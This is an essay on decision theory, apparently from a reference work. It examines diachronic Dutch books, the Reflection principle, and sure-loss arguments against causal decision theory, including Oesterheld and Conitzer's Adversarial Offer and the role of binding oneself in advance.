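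A change of mind can also be faultless. In a case from Frank Arntzenius that Briggs discusses, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of it with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path and certain of it, but on arrival your credence will drop to ½, because you would have had the same memories either way. Neither credence seems unreasonable at the time. On the path, you would still want to stop yourself from later accepting 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if you took the mountains. You could leave orders with a broker, or carry a note that the monks could not forge. The note would preserve your credence by giving you evidence, which seems better than forcing yourself to believe something your evidence on arrival would not support.

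### Incoherence and self-doubt

Christensen concludes from such cases that diachronic Dutch books are no guide to rationality. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because inference and planning depend on some coherence over time, enough to rule out policies for changing one's beliefs that are "senseless or insupportable" from one's current point of view. On this view, the Dutch book against agents that don't conditionalise reveals real incoherence, while the one against agents that violate Reflection reveals only self-doubt.

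An agent doubts itself, in this sense, if it believes or suspects that its beliefs are incoherent. Someone who believes both A and not-A must have a false belief. Someone who believes that they hold both of those beliefs must also be wrong about something, but their belief about themselves could be true, and they may have good evidence for it.

Briggs separates the two kinds of book by asking whether the bets that an agent's actual credences support would lose in every possible world, including worlds where nobody makes them. An agent has its rule for responding to E whether or not E is true, so the bets against a bad rule lose in every world. In the Reflection book, E is itself a claim about the agent's later credence. In a world where that credence is 0.4, the agent may differ from how it actually is, and its actual credences need not support selling at $0.40 there.

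Briggs keeps a qualified form of Reflection. An agent should defer to its later credence if it is certain that it will conditionalise, and that what it conditionalises on will be true. Under some idealising assumptions, this follows from the laws of probability alone. An agent that expects to go wrong should correct for the expected error. If the agent in the barometer example thinks its later credence of 0.4 will be 0.2 too low, its credence in rain given the drop to 0.4 should be 0.6, which is the credence it has.

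The test is disputed. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that it is too strict and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes a standard modelled on logical inconsistency, under which an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard the one-time books succeed and the Reflection book fails, but it remains open whether any book for conditionalisation succeeds, so the case against Reflection is stronger than the case for conditionalisation.

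### Is refusing later an option now?

An agent may not know whether it will respond badly to evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that learning E will take its credence to 0.4, and that otherwise it will conditionalise. It would then value having the buy-back offer withdrawn at one cent. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, argues that such uncertainty can lead an agent to make choices that together guarantee a loss, without the agent being irrational, and compares this to insurance. A homeowner who pays for fire cover has not made a mistake if the house never burns down. But the homeowner can't prevent a fire by deciding not to have one, whereas the agent, it seems, can decide not to sell.

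In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) denies that refusing on Tuesday is one of the agent's options on Monday. He holds that an agent must be able to carry out each of its options and believe that it can, and that its options must depend only on its beliefs and desires. He argues that only decisions the agent can make now meet all three conditions. The agent can decide on Monday to refuse on Tuesday, but an irresolute agent expects to reverse that decision.

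Hedden concludes that nobody can assess a sequence of acts as rational or irrational, and so that a loss from the whole sequence proves nothing about the credences behind it. Hedden counts the Dutch books against violations of conditionalisation and Reflection as cases of "Diachronic Tragedy". Another case is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a socialist at 20 and will be a reactionary at 60. When he is young he gives $50,000 to the left, although he knows that he will later cancel it out by giving $50,000 to the right. At both ages he would prefer neither gift to both.

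Hedden's claim goes further than Levi's complaint that the agent never has the option of refusing everything, because Hedden derives it from a general theory of what options are. Binding can still help. If a decision on Monday would prevent the sale on Tuesday, the agent can and should make that decision, and paying the bookmaker nine cents would be a mistake. If no such decision would last, the best the agent can do is pay nine cents to avoid an expected loss of ten.

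Hedden also favours the broader view that all requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a single time. That view would rule out any requirement on how Tuesday's credences should follow from Monday's, and Briggs's point about planning counts against the view. But one can criticise the agent in the barometer example without assessing anything it does on Tuesday. If on Monday it endorses a rule that will take it to 0.4, while thinking that rain is 60% likely given E, its attitudes on Monday already conflict. An agent that merely predicts the drop, as it might predict the effect of a drug, has no such conflict.

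## Sure loss from causal decision theory

The agent in the barometer example lost money because its credences were going to change in a way it could not endorse beforehand. A causal decision theorist can face a sure loss even if its tastes never change and it updates by conditionalisation. It uses one set of probabilities to evaluate the act it is choosing now and another to predict the acts it will choose later, and a seller can profit from the difference.

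### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who offers a buyer two closed boxes at $1 each. He may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both seller and buyer think her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, so he cares only about his average winnings, and he has no way to choose at random.

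| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A box he buys contains money only if her prediction was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. He therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT uses this calculation and recommends buying neither box.

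CDT uses the probabilities that the buyer gives to the contents of the boxes before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. A box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. This sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing $3. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 after the $1 price is subtracted. Buying neither box is worth $0, so the buyer takes a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

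After buying the box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than he paid, because his purchase is evidence of what she predicted. He could have foreseen this regret, but CDT gives it no weight.

So far the loss is only an expected one. To make it certain, the seller could let the buyer return the box for a small fee. The buyer would accept and lose the fee. But a buyer who foresaw that he would return the box wouldn't buy it.

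The same weakness affects a more general construction, which applies to any act whose causal and evidential expected utilities differ, provided the agent is not already certain whether it will perform the act. Suppose the buyer is equally likely to buy either box and is sure that the seller predicted one of them. Just before he chooses, a bookmaker sells him a side bet for two cents. If he buys box 1, the bet pays him the amount by which his result falls short of $0.50, and he pays the excess if he does better. In advance, he expects to gain ½ × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375 from the bet. At the moment of choice, he uses CDT and gives box 1 an even chance of containing money. The bet is then worthless to him, so he sells it back for one cent. A myopic buyer loses a cent every time, but a foresighted one sees that he would sell the bet back at a loss and declines it.

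### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem by putting the extra choice first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict his answer to this, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to a course of action for Tuesday. A foresighted causal decision theorist reasons as follows:

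1. On Tuesday, at least one box will seem to be worth $0.50 more than its price, so he will buy one.
2. On Monday, that purchase is not among the acts he can choose. He can only predict it, as he might predict the weather, and he expects it to match what the seller predicted. If she predicted box 1, he will probably buy box 1, and likewise for box 2. Either way he has a 75% chance of losing $1 and a 25% chance of gaining $2, an average of −$0.25.
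3. Paying costs him $0.20, which is less than $0.25, so he pays.

He is certain to lose $0.20, although he could have avoided this by refusing both offers. Unlike the ticket holder, who was going to be tired on Tuesday, this buyer wants the same thing on both days and learns nothing in between.

A bookmaker must not know more than the agent, and one might object that the seller breaks this rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a separate predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed, so that she would know no more about their contents than the buyer.

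The loss depends on the buyer using CDT on Tuesday, not on Monday. If he used EDT on Monday but knew he would use CDT on Tuesday, he would still pay, because his forecast of how Tuesday's purchase will turn out is the same under both theories. If he used CDT on Monday but expected to use EDT on Tuesday, he would have no reason to pay, because he would expect to buy neither box.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer gives the same diagnosis of a similar case. An agent must enter one of two rooms. Room 1 contains $35. Room 2 contains an envelope with $40 and two closed boxes that hold $100 between them, and the agent may take one of the three. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or $50 in each box if it expected the agent to take the envelope. Calculated from the agent's unconditional credences, the boxes' expected values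 always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. An agent that knows it follows CDT therefore expects to take an empty box if it enters Room 2, so it chooses Room 1.

Spencer regards binding oneself in advance as a sensible precaution for an agent that is going to choose badly. The agent's mistake is being disposed to take a box when it could have $40. A perfectly rational agent would not need protection from its own choices, and would always prefer a decision in which it can secure $40 to one in which it is certain to get $35.

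### Psycho Insurance

In a case that Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), calls Psycho Insurance, the agent loses without paying anyone for protection. An agent may press a button or leave it alone. If a highly reliable predictor expected it to press, pressing costs $1. If the predictor expected it not to, pressing earns $1. Before the agent learns the outcome, it may bet that the prediction was accurate, which pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it was not. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, sets out the four combinations:

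| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected no pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | +$1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet is worth taking if the agent is more than 75% confident in the prediction. It is that confident, so it will bet whether or not it has pressed the button, and a foresighted agent takes this into account when deciding whether to press. Let c be its credence that the predictor expected it to press. Pressing costs it $0.50 for certain. Not pressing has a causal expected value of −$1.50 × c + $0.50 × (1 − c), or $0.50 − $2 × c, which is below −$0.50 whenever c is greater than ½. An agent that starts with c above ½ therefore presses, bets and loses $0.50, although it could have avoided any loss by neither pressing nor betting. An agent following EDT would leave the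 button alone and take the bet, which would probably earn it $0.50.

The argument assumes that c stays above ½ while the agent makes up its mind. Some causalists reject that assumption, while others deny that anyone could set up such cases.

### Is the buyer predictable?

The seller needs very little predictive accuracy, which matters because a causal decision theorist might object that nobody can predict such an agent well enough. If she filled one of the boxes at random, a determined buyer would get the empty one half the time. If she can do any better than that, she can profit by adjusting the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He would expect a net gain of at least ½ × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 from at least one box, but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

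People are generally at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the Adversarial Offer to rock-paper-scissors, where players try to be unpredictable but most follow patterns anyway. One online program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller with a copy of its code could predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

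Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a version of the impossibility reply for another of Ahmed's cases. In "Newcomb Insurance", the agent takes one box or two and must then bet on whether the predictor foresaw its choice. Neal accepts that a moderately accurate predictor could stage the ordinary Newcomb problem using statistical patterns in people's choices, but argues that nobody could stage the insurance version without simulating the participants' thoughts. A participant who might be the simulation cannot treat the prediction as fixed, because its choice may determine the prediction. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends the sensible act.

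The reply seems weaker against the Adversarial Offer. Neal stresses that a participant who uses CDT to choose a complete strategy for Newcomb Insurance can keep changing its mind, because each tentative decision changes what it believes about the prediction. The buyer has a similar problem, because the more he leans towards box 1, the more likely it seems that box 1 is empty. But Neal grants that participants in Newcomb Insurance will eventually choose something. The buyer will too, and the seller needs only a slight statistical edge in predicting his choice. Simulation matters more where the buyer is a program and the seller predicts its choice by running its code.

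The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. At least one box always contains $3, so he would have at least an even chance of getting it and would gain $0.50 or more on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the coin, because the coin's expected value is only the average of the two boxes' values. At best the buyer is indifferent, and if he breaks ties alphabetically, he remains predictable.

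They suppose that if a buyer tosses a coin when indifferent, the seller can see him take it out and then empties both boxes. Tossing the coin would now lose the buyer about $1, so CDT recommends against it and he is predictable again. They consider this no less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice. But it makes the case more contrived, since the seller now has to watch the buyer and tamper with the boxes. A buyer with a private source of randomness and a rule of using it when indifferent could not be exploited in the original case.

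### Looking for a stable choice

Some causalists add such a rule by requiring that a choice be ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if CDT would still rank it highest if the agent knew it was going to choose that option. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but no option is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer knew he would take box 1, he would prefer box 2, and vice versa. If he knew he would take neither, he would think both were probably full and would want to buy one.

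If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, tossing it to choose a box is ratifiable and profitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond with a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss the coin. A buyer who knew that he would toss it would then rather keep his dollar, so again no option is ratifiable.

Schwarz develops the idea of stability further. On his view, an agent should judge its options by the credences it has at the end of deliberation, which reflect what it has become inclined to do. An equilibrium is a state of decision or indecision that still looks best by the credences that go with it. Psycho Insurance seems to have three, if the predictor can foresee even how an undecided agent will end up acting:

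- The agent decides to press. It expects to lose $0.50, and thinks that leaving the button alone would have cost it $1.50.
- It decides not to press. It expects to gain $0.50, and thinks that pressing would have lost it $0.50.
- It remains evenly undecided. This is worth $0 on average, because the predictor will have foreseen the outcome either way, while settling on either act would be worth −$0.50.

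Schwarz's "best-equilibrium" CDT selects the second. An agent that begins with c at 0.7 should not keep it there, because its credence about the prediction depends on its credence about what it will do. As the agent becomes convinced that it should not press the button, c falls towards zero and the sure loss disappears. A more permissive version of CDT, which accepts any equilibrium, may still allow the loss.

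Schwarz doubts even that. Whether pressing is stable depends on what the agent would do if, contrary to its expectation, it didn't press the button. If it would still trust the predictor, it would bet and lose $1.50. But it might instead conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, decline the bet and break even. Not pressing would then be better, so pressing would not be an equilibrium. Critics of backward induction raise a similar doubt.

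This way out requires an equilibrium without a loss, and the Adversarial Offer may have none. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses the Opt-Out case and sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice on Tuesday. He thinks the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and should not pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. In that case, Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, which again gives the buyer no reason to pay. He can also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything in such a problem. On that view, an agent that expected to buy a box anyway should pay the $0.20, and Schwarz is unsure how bad that would be. He denies that CDT licenses both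 of the choices that make up the loss.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. The buyer has no coin to randomise with, and however long he hesitates, he will end up with box 1, box 2 or neither. The seller predicts which correctly three times out of four. Best-equilibrium CDT then has no equilibrium to recommend. It is plausible that he should buy nothing, but this verdict rests on Schwarz's intuition about the case, and a causalist would still have to find a principle that implies it.

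### Caution as a defence

The proof that one of the boxes must look like a bargain assumes that the buyer has a single credence in each prediction. He might instead use several probability functions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected value, both boxes look like bad purchases. He will refuse them on Tuesday, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because on every function his expected payoff is $1,000 higher than if he takes only one.

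Oesterheld and Conitzer list this among the substantial changes that CDT needs, rather than as a defence of the theory as it stands. It also brings back an earlier difficulty, since Jaffray's foresighted agent disliked unknown odds in a similar way and ended up a dollar worse off than it needed to be.

Risk aversion is another form of caution. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, applies it to Spencer's two rooms, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In Buchak's theory, the value of an option is the utility of its worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the possible improvements on it. The weight of each improvement is not the probability p of doing at least that well, but some function r(p), such as p². Suppose the agent in Room 2 has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected it to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. Either box then has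 a 0.75 chance of containing at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of containing $100, so it is worth

$50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25

The envelope is worth $40, so the agent takes it. If the agent expects to do this, it enters Room 2 and the puzzle disappears. Solomon does not insist that risk aversion is rational. Causalists who think it irrational can dismiss the envelope's appeal as a product of the same error, although Solomon concedes that this doesn't explain why entering Room 1 seems wrong. Even a risk-averse agent will take a box if it is sure enough that the predictor expected it to take the envelope.

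Solomon does not discuss the Adversarial Offer, whose buyer is risk-neutral by stipulation, but the same formula can be applied to a cautious buyer. With r(p) = p² and an even chance of $3, a box is worth −$1 + $3 × 0.25 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. Now suppose the seller's accuracy is 90% and the prize is $5. At least one box must still have an even chance or better of containing money, so he values it at −$1 + $5 × 0.25 = $0.25 or more, and will buy. On Monday, however, he expects only a 10% chance of finding the money, which makes Tuesday's purchase worth −$1 + $5 × 0.01 = −$0.95. He would then pay up to 95 cents to avoid it, while a risk-neutral buyer would pay at most 50 cents, so his risk aversion makes him more profitable to this seller.

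### Two rational choices, one bad result

A causalist can also accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality. Gallow does this in *Escaping the Cycle* for a case with three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor that is 80% accurate. The predictor leaves nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, puts $100 in the next one (B follows A, C follows B and A follows C) and puts an invoice for $100 in the one after that. The agent picks a box, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next. According to CDT, the next box is always worth $70 more than the one the agent is holding, so the agent pays. But the box the agent ends up with is worth nothing on average, so the agent loses $60 on average, and could have picked that box for free at the start.

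Gallow calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". If an agent cannot bind its future self, its earlier and later selves are like separate people, and each may act rationally while together they do badly. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz likewise says an agent should treat its future acts like those of another agent, since it controls only its present choice. But he rejects Gallow's comparison in this case, because both selves want the largest total payoff, and people who cared only about the total good of their community would never create a tragedy of the commons.

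Spencer shows how an agent's earlier and later selves can conflict even when they share an aim. In a variation on Ahmed's insurance cases, a transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if it expected the agent to take both. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 90% reliable and begins with even credences about which prediction was made. Each cell gives the value of a pair of acts, first by the earlier self's credences and then by the later self's.

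| | Bet that the prediction was right | Bet that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | −$25, +$55 | +$25, +$25 |
| Take both boxes | −$15, −$15 | +$35, −$45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows, and the later self does better by betting that the prediction was right, however many boxes it took. Together these choices guarantee a loss of $15, whereas the opposite choices would have guaranteed a gain of $25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each have a compelling reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Spencer thinks both choices are rational, and that an agent can therefore be exploitable over time without being irrational.

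The excuse does not apply to the two rooms. If the agent thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value entering Room 2 at $50 if the agent then takes a box, and at $40 if the agent takes the envelope. Both plans are better than the $35 in Room 1, so no conflict between the selves explains why the agent enters Room 1. The same is true of the Opt-Out case. If the buyer's unconditional credences on Monday are even between the two boxes, then by those credences refusing to pay and then buying a box is worth $0.50, refusing both offers is worth nothing, and paying is worth −$0.20. He ranks paying below every plan that involves refusing to pay, and pays only because he cannot choose on Monday what he will do on Tuesday.

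## When binding removes the loss and what it costs

If the buyer in the Opt-Out case could settle on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, he would be choosing between whole plans and would never choose to pay. How much this helps him depends on when he can bind himself and which plans are open to him.

### Choosing a whole plan at the start

Suppose an agent can pick any plan for a whole series of offers and is certain to carry it out. Let u(p, s) be what plan p pays in state s, and let q be a plan that pays more than p in every state. CDT gives the states the same probabilities whichever plan the agent is considering, so

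EU(p) = Σ P(s) × u(p, s) < Σ P(s) × u(q, s) = EU(q)

Plan q "dominates" plan p, so the agent ranks q above p and does not pick p. Refusing every offer pays zero in every state, so if that plan is available, it dominates every plan that loses money in every state.

EDT lets the probabilities vary with the plan, so it can recommend a dominated plan. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it recommends taking one box, although taking both dominates. But an average of negative numbers is negative whatever the weights, so EDT also ranks refusing every bet above any plan that loses in every state. The result does not require expected utility. Jaffray points out that an agent who dislikes unknown odds can always secure an undominated plan by enforcing the plan it judges best at the start.

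When an agent has infinitely many plans to choose from, there may be no best one. Meacham imagines an agent that will receive any whole number of dollars it names. Whatever it names, a larger number would have been better, so it has to choose a dominated option. But it has no reason to choose one that is worse than refusing.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees the offers and has a binding device that is available in time, costs nothing and never fails. It also assumes that the agent can bind itself to refuse every offer. Without a binding device, the agent in the barometer example could refuse Monday's bets but would still sell on Tuesday. Skyrms writes, "Deciding now not to bet ever is not an option," but a binding device would make it one. The agent could even profit from the bookmaker's offer of a cent for every deal by binding itself to accept Monday's two bets and refuse Tuesday's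 offer. By its credences on Monday, that plan is worth two cents.

Comparing whole plans can be a lot of work. Suppose a bookmaker makes five yes-or-no offers, and before each one the agent learns whether some event has happened. The agent might have to answer in 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 situations, so it has 2⁶² possible plans, or more than four quintillion. Backward induction would need only 62 comparisons, but it finds the best plan only if the agent's later preferences agree with its earlier ones, and then the agent doesn't need to bind itself. An agent that only wants to avoid a sure loss can skip the search and bind itself to refuse every offer, but it will miss any good ones.

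The commitment has to cover the combination of acts, because ruling out bad acts one at a time is not always enough. Jaffray considers an agent whose successive selves each promise just to avoid acts that appear only in dominated plans. This protects the agent from money pumps, in which it pays to return to a position it has already been in, and from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray constructs a tree in which every act belongs to at least one undominated plan, and the agent still combines these acts into a dominated plan.

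### Three ways to bind the buyer

The table uses Oesterheld and Conitzer's figures to show what would happen if the buyer could commit himself in advance. It assumes that the seller's prediction of what he will end up buying is 75% accurate, whether or not he has bound himself. The last column gives the average results that an onlooker who knows this would expect.

| Binding available | What CDT recommends | Value to the buyer as he chooses | Average result |
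|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| On Monday, to buying nothing only | Bind himself to buying nothing | $0 | $0 |
| On Monday, to any plan | Bind himself to buying a box | At least $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| On Saturday, before the prediction, to any plan | Bind himself to buying nothing | $0 | $0 |

If the only device available on Monday is free and commits him to buying nothing, he compares $0 for using it with −$0.20 for opting out and −$0.25 for facing the sale unbound. He uses the device and loses nothing.

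He does worse if he can bind himself to any plan on Monday. Buying nothing still dominates opting out, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, so he no longer pays the $0.20. But buying nothing does not dominate buying a box, which earns $2 if the box is full. Since he can now choose on Monday to bind himself to buying a box, CDT evaluates that choice as it would on Tuesday, when at least one box looks worth $0.50 more than its price. He therefore binds himself to buying that box and takes an expected loss of $0.25 instead of a sure loss of $0.20.

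With a perfect predictor, that loss would also be certain, since the buyer would be sure to get an empty box and lose his dollar. Yet no plan he chose would be dominated, because the box would have been full if the predictor had predicted something else. The argument about whole plans rules out plans that lose in every state CDT considers, including states that the agent is certain will not accompany its choice. When a prediction depends on what the agent will do, the argument therefore does not rule out every sure loss.

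Spencer's two-room case shows that binding can leave such an agent much worse off. Without binding, the agent takes the $35 in Room 1. If it could choose "enter Room 2 and take a box" as a single act, it would prefer that, and with an almost perfect predictor it would nearly always find the box empty. Spencer doesn't think such extended acts are ever options for an agent.

Binding can also prevent wasted effort without reducing the danger that causes it. Meacham discusses a man in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo, who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor expected him to visit. Each time he makes progress towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. Jackals will eat anyone still outside at nightfall, which is five hours away, and he wastes four of those hours. If he could bind himself, he would pick a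 city, keep walking and spend the evening in a tavern, but Death would be just as likely to find him.

On Saturday the seller has not yet made her prediction, so the buyer's commitment can influence it. If he binds himself to buying box 1, he will probably cause her to leave it empty, and he counts that effect when he follows CDT. Committing to buy any box then has an expected value of −$0.25, so he binds himself to buying nothing. This works only if his commitment affects her prediction. If she relied on a brain scan from Friday and could not detect his Saturday commitment, he would be in the same position as on Monday.

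### What the buyer would pay for the device

On Monday, the buyer values facing the sale unbound at −$0.25 and binding himself to the better-looking box at $0.50 or more. If he can pay and fix his purchase in a single act, he will pay up to $0.75, and possibly more, for a device that lets him choose any plan. If the seller's opt-out is still available, his alternative to binding is worth −$0.20, so he will pay $0.05 less. On Saturday, when the device would do him some good, he would pay at most $0.25.

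The Monday price is remarkable because the device would hardly change what he does. He would buy a box on Tuesday whether he was bound or was unbound with no opt-out. If he has paid $0.70 for the device, he loses $0.95 on average. He values the same purchase at −$0.25 when he predicts it but at $0.50 or more when he chooses it. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces CDT's guaranteed losses to this special perspective on one's own acts, from which connections visible to any observer either disappear or do not count.

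The price also depends on his paying for the device and binding himself at the same moment. Suppose he must decide at nine o'clock whether to acquire the device but cannot use it until ten. At nine he can only predict what he will do at ten, and he predicts that he will bind himself to a box and lose $0.25 on average. Without the device he would opt out and lose $0.20, so he would pay up to $0.05 not to have it.

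These values all use the credences he has before he deliberates. Once he is certain that he will choose box 1, the binding is worth −$0.25 to him, the same amount he expects from facing the sale unbound. The $0.75 is therefore a problem for the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack, but not necessarily for Schwarz's, which uses the credences he has at the end of deliberation.

Choosing whole plans raises a separate difficulty in Schwarz's version of the case, from *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both or let a coin decide. The predictor can foresee which of these the agent chooses but not how the coin will land. The agent then bets on whether the predictor got the number of boxes right. A bet that the prediction was right wins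 $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

An agent that decides one step at a time knows that it will bet on the prediction being right. Taking one box is therefore a stable choice, and the agent ends up with $125. An agent that chooses both steps together cannot settle on that plan, because once it is confident that the box is full, it expects more, $175, from taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. Its only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which brings in $75 on average.

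For any given contents of the box, the second agent's plan does at least as well as the first agent's choices. The second agent still ends up poorer because the predictor foresees the coin toss and is less likely to fill the box. The argument about whole plans compares plans against a fixed set of possible states. It does not show that being able to choose between plans makes an agent better off, since that ability may affect what a predictor does.

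### The fee is the price of a binding

Paying the seller on Monday commits the buyer, even though he supposedly cannot commit himself then. It removes Tuesday's choice and ensures that he buys nothing. The outcome is the same as with the free device that commits him to buying nothing, except that he is $0.20 poorer. In this Dutch book, the seller is therefore selling precommitment to an irresolute agent, as the dealer did to the ticket holder and the bookmaker did to the owner of the rain bet. The seller creates the need for the commitment and is the only one who can supply it.

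She could charge him more than she does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if she expects him to buy a box, she will hope he refuses to opt out, because she would make $0.25 on average from the sale.

If the loss depends on there being only one supplier, competition should reduce it. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if their preferences are inconsistent over time and they are wrong about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit such consumers.

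Their theorem does not involve predictors, but competition could also affect the Opt-Out case. If several locksmiths offered to lock the buyer's wallet until Wednesday, the fee would fall towards the cost of a lock. If they competed to sell devices that could commit him to any plan, he would use one to commit himself to buying a box, and the expected loss would return. Competition between sellers of boxes would help him more. A box holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so rivals who could predict him equally well would undercut one another until boxes cost about that much. He would then break even on average on Tuesday and have no reason to pay to avoid the purchase.

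### Devices that cost money or sometimes fail

Suppose a device costs c and works with probability r. If it works, the agent loses nothing further, and if it fails, the agent faces the loss L that it foresaw. The expected loss is then

c + (1 − r)L

If a binding device costs c and works with probability r, the expected loss with it is c + (1 − r)L, where L is the loss without it. The device is worth having if this is less than L, which means c must be less than rL. For the buyer, L is $0.25. A device that costs $0.05 and works 80% of the time leaves him with an expected loss of $0.05 + 0.2 × $0.25 = $0.10, half the seller's $0.20 fee. With a free device, his expected loss would be lower than her fee as long as the device worked more than 20% of the time.

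An agent who pays for a perfectly reliable binding device still has a sure loss, though a smaller one than without it. If the device is free but sometimes fails, he no longer has a sure loss, because he might end up with a full box, but he still has an expected one.

The formula leaves out what the agent gives up when the device works, since a locked wallet also prevents good purchases. If g is the average gain that the agent forgoes while bound, the expected cost rises to c + (1 − r)L + rg. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an honest dealer will come by on Tuesday with something that costs $1 and is worth $3 to the agent. Then g is $0.20, and even a free and perfect lock costs him as much as the seller's fee. A device that blocked only the seller's boxes would avoid this cost.

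Binding can fail predictably rather than by chance. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* studies consumers who, like those Strotz described, keep wanting to spend sooner than they had planned. They can put their money in an asset that they must start selling one period before they receive the proceeds. Laibson calls this an "imperfect commitment technology". It prevents a consumer from spending the money on impulse today, but not from starting a sale today to spend the money next period.

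A binding device may also have to hold against an agent who badly wants to escape it. Suppose that on Monday the buyer binds himself to buy nothing. On Tuesday he is 75% confident that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes. In his view, at least one box then has at least an 87.5% chance of containing $3, so it is worth at least $1.62 more than its price. He would pay up to that amount to escape a commitment he was glad to make the day before. If the person who controls his wallet accepts bribes, r is close to zero.

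### Offers that come as a surprise

An agent can plan for an offer only if it knows the offer might come. Oesterheld and Conitzer set aside the seller's offer to take back a box for a small fee because a buyer could foresee it. If the offer comes as a surprise, it does cause a sure loss. But committing in advance never to return anything would have left the buyer worse off on average, with a box worth $0.75 that cost him $1.

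Such a loss does not count as exploitation under Gustafsson's test, because the agent did not know the whole decision problem in advance. Skyrms distinguishes a bettor who reveals his whole strategy before the first bet from one who trades at the agent's posted prices without revealing his strategy first. An agent that conditionalises is safe from a Dutch book in both cases. An agent that updates by another rule can lose in both, but in the second it gets no warning that would prompt it to bind itself.

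In theory, an agent could prepare for offers it has not heard of by binding itself to one of Meacham's comprehensive strategies, which settles its answer to any offer it could face. A real agent could not write out such a strategy, but it might instead forbid itself all deals after Monday. That would leave it with only Monday's bets, which cannot guarantee a loss if its credences that day obey the laws of probability. This again costs the agent g, which is harder to estimate the less the agent knows about what is coming.

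An agent that only suspects it will receive the offer, with probability q, should pay for a device only if c is less than r × q × L. If the chance of meeting the seller is one in ten, the buyer should pay no more than 2.5 cents for a perfect commitment to buying nothing.

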